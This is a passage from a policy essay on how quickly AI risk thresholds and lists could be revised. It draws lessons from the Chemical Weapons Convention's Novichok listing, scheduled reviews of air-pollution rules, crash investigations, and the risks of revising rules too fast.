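| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 27.1 |

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the dates up to Russia's objection, and the last two come from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The process took 27 months, about as long as the Commission has spent on its compute threshold without adopting a new one.

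Without an objection, the change could have applied about eight months earlier, from around October 2019. The UK had accused Russia of the attack, which Russia denied, so the accused country was able to delay the response. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Russia had its own proposal, but the OPCW's staff thought part of it didn't meet the treaty's criteria. Russia dropped that part in September 2019, and the conference approved both proposals together.

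Counting from the attack also makes the revision look faster than it was. According to Kelle, the OPCW's scientific advisers looked at reports of these agents in 2011 but found nothing they could verify. Costanzi and Koblentz say that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept quiet for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon. An AI developer or security agency that discovers a new dangerous ability would have a similar reason not to announce it. A faster procedure can't help while the people with the evidence keep it private.

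The EU's delegated acts already take effect in much the same way if neither Parliament nor the Council objects, but the AI Act sets no deadline for the earlier steps. Lawmakers could let the scientific panel or a group of member states propose a new threshold, and give the Commission 90 days to accept it or publish its reasons for refusing. The proposed international AI body could have a similar procedure for its thresholds from the start.

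State legislatures could let an agency's new definition take effect unless they object within 90 days. Courts in several states have struck down similar arrangements, ruling that a legislature must pass a law to overrule an agency. A definition that expires unless legislators confirm it would probably be legally safer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits the role of its lists of chemicals, called schedules, and this may be its most useful idea. The treaty covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule. The schedules determine only what countries must declare and what inspectors check. The Salisbury attack was therefore illegal under the treaty in 2018, more than two years before the poison was added to the schedules.

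State lawmakers could apply this by deleting the list of dangers from the definition of catastrophic risk and keeping the level of harm. Any foreseeable incident in which a frontier model materially contributed to more than 50 deaths would then count, including the false dam warnings in the earlier example. But developers would know less precisely what to test for and might argue about what was foreseeable. The core of NIST's framework already takes this open-ended approach.

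Agreeing on Novichoks was also easier than agreeing on an AI capability would be. The OPCW's advisers reportedly found no peaceful use for these agents, so companies had little reason to defend them. But an AI's ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. And each new entry on the schedules is a chemical formula, sometimes covering a whole family of related molecules, so governments that distrust each other can still agree on what it includes.

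Precise lists can still miss things. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that wasn't on any schedule. It combined structural features of several chemicals the members had just added.

### Rules with a review date

Many laws and policies tell officials to reconsider a rule every few years. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US examples of "planned adaptation", which requires both a prior commitment to review a rule and an organised effort to gather new evidence for the review. They found five among 32 initiatives, which were mostly on health, safety and the environment.

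The survey excluded more than half of the initiatives considered because it could not be confirmed that they had taken place or had substantively changed a rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it and left the rules alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any case where a study had led to a change. The survey was informal and ended in 2009, so it may have missed some successes.

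Air pollution regulation is the most complete of the five examples. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. The reviews were often late, and some started only after lawsuits. Still, the agency finished reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the limits, tightening some and relaxing others. Congress also funded research in time for the reviews of airborne particles. As the evidence improved, the EPA moved from limiting all particles to limiting the smaller ones that do the most harm.

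Air crash investigators, by contrast, don't follow a schedule. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. Since 1975 it has been independent of the department that regulates airlines. Authorities have carried out more than 80% of its recommendations, which number well over 10,000.

McCray and colleagues noticed that outsiders had imposed these arrangements on the agencies, as Congress did with the air-quality reviews. In all five cases, one group reviewed the evidence and another decided whether to change the rule.

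IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a report on a 2016 conference, took the idea to newer technologies, including self-driving cars and synthetic biology. Applying it to AI would mean different changes for each body:

- The EU could replace "when necessary" in Article 51(3) with a date. A yearly decision to keep or change the compute threshold, with published reasons, would also be a natural time to consider the clearer rebuttal procedure that some experts wanted.
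- California already has a yearly review of its thresholds. Its lawmakers could add the list of dangers to that review and pay for research to inform it.
- NIST could publish the result of each review, even when it changes nothing, so that outsiders could tell whether its promised reviews take place.

An AI equivalent of the crash investigators would need new laws giving it a right to companies' records and requiring companies to preserve them. METR could examine the Hugging Face intrusion because OpenAI allowed it to.

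Both approaches depend on conditions that AI doesn't fully meet. The EPA can measure pollution with instruments and link it to hospital admissions over decades. If the length of tasks that AI models can do kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 33,000-fold in five years, so a five-year cycle would be far too slow for cyber offence. Aviation investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, and crashes are difficult to hide, whereas an AI agent can break into a system without anyone noticing for weeks.

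### The case against speed

Companies need some stability to comply with a rule, especially when planning training runs that take months. Frequent changes also reward waiting. McCray and colleagues point out that it seems unfair to make someone comply with a rule that may soon be relaxed. For example, the EU recently delayed its August 2026 high-risk duties by 16 months, so companies that had prepared for the original date spent money early, while competitors that waited gained time.

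Each time a rule is reopened, lobbyists also get another chance to change it. Spain used the Digital Omnibus to propose its ban on intimate-imagery systems, but the same bill postponed protection for job applicants. Large companies can send lawyers to every review, while a charity with three staff may manage only one. McCray and colleagues suggest this may be why public-interest groups rarely campaign for regular reviews, even of rules they dislike. If the EU reconsidered its compute threshold every year, France and Germany could press for a higher one each time.

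Faster revision also means acting on weaker evidence, so there will be more false alarms. In the fentanyl case, a wrong listing could send someone to prison. For AI the consequences are usually milder, such as testers spending months on a harm that never appears or a small developer abandoning a useful product. But false alarms also make people, including the companies being regulated, less willing to believe the next warning.

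The most serious objection to faster revision is that a quick procedure works just as well for deletions. The White House has already tried to use NIST's flexible procedure this way, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both dropped or loosened commitments. A slow legislature makes a good list harder to weaken quickly. If an agency can add emotional dependence within a month, whoever runs it in five years might remove other risks just as fast.

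The objections about certainty and lobbying apply mainly to reopening a whole text and less to making a narrow addition. Lawmakers can reduce the danger from deletions by making risks harder to remove than to add. An agency could add a risk quickly for a limited time, but removing one would take longer and require published evidence that the danger had gone. The AI Act's conditions for deleting a high-risk use already work partly like this.

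If adding risks is easier than removing them, lists would tend to grow until nobody could test for everything on them. The obvious remedy is for temporary listings to expire automatically unless someone presents new evidence for renewing them. The DEA's temporary drug listings had a similar time limit of two years, with a possible one-year extension, but Congress overrode it ten times.
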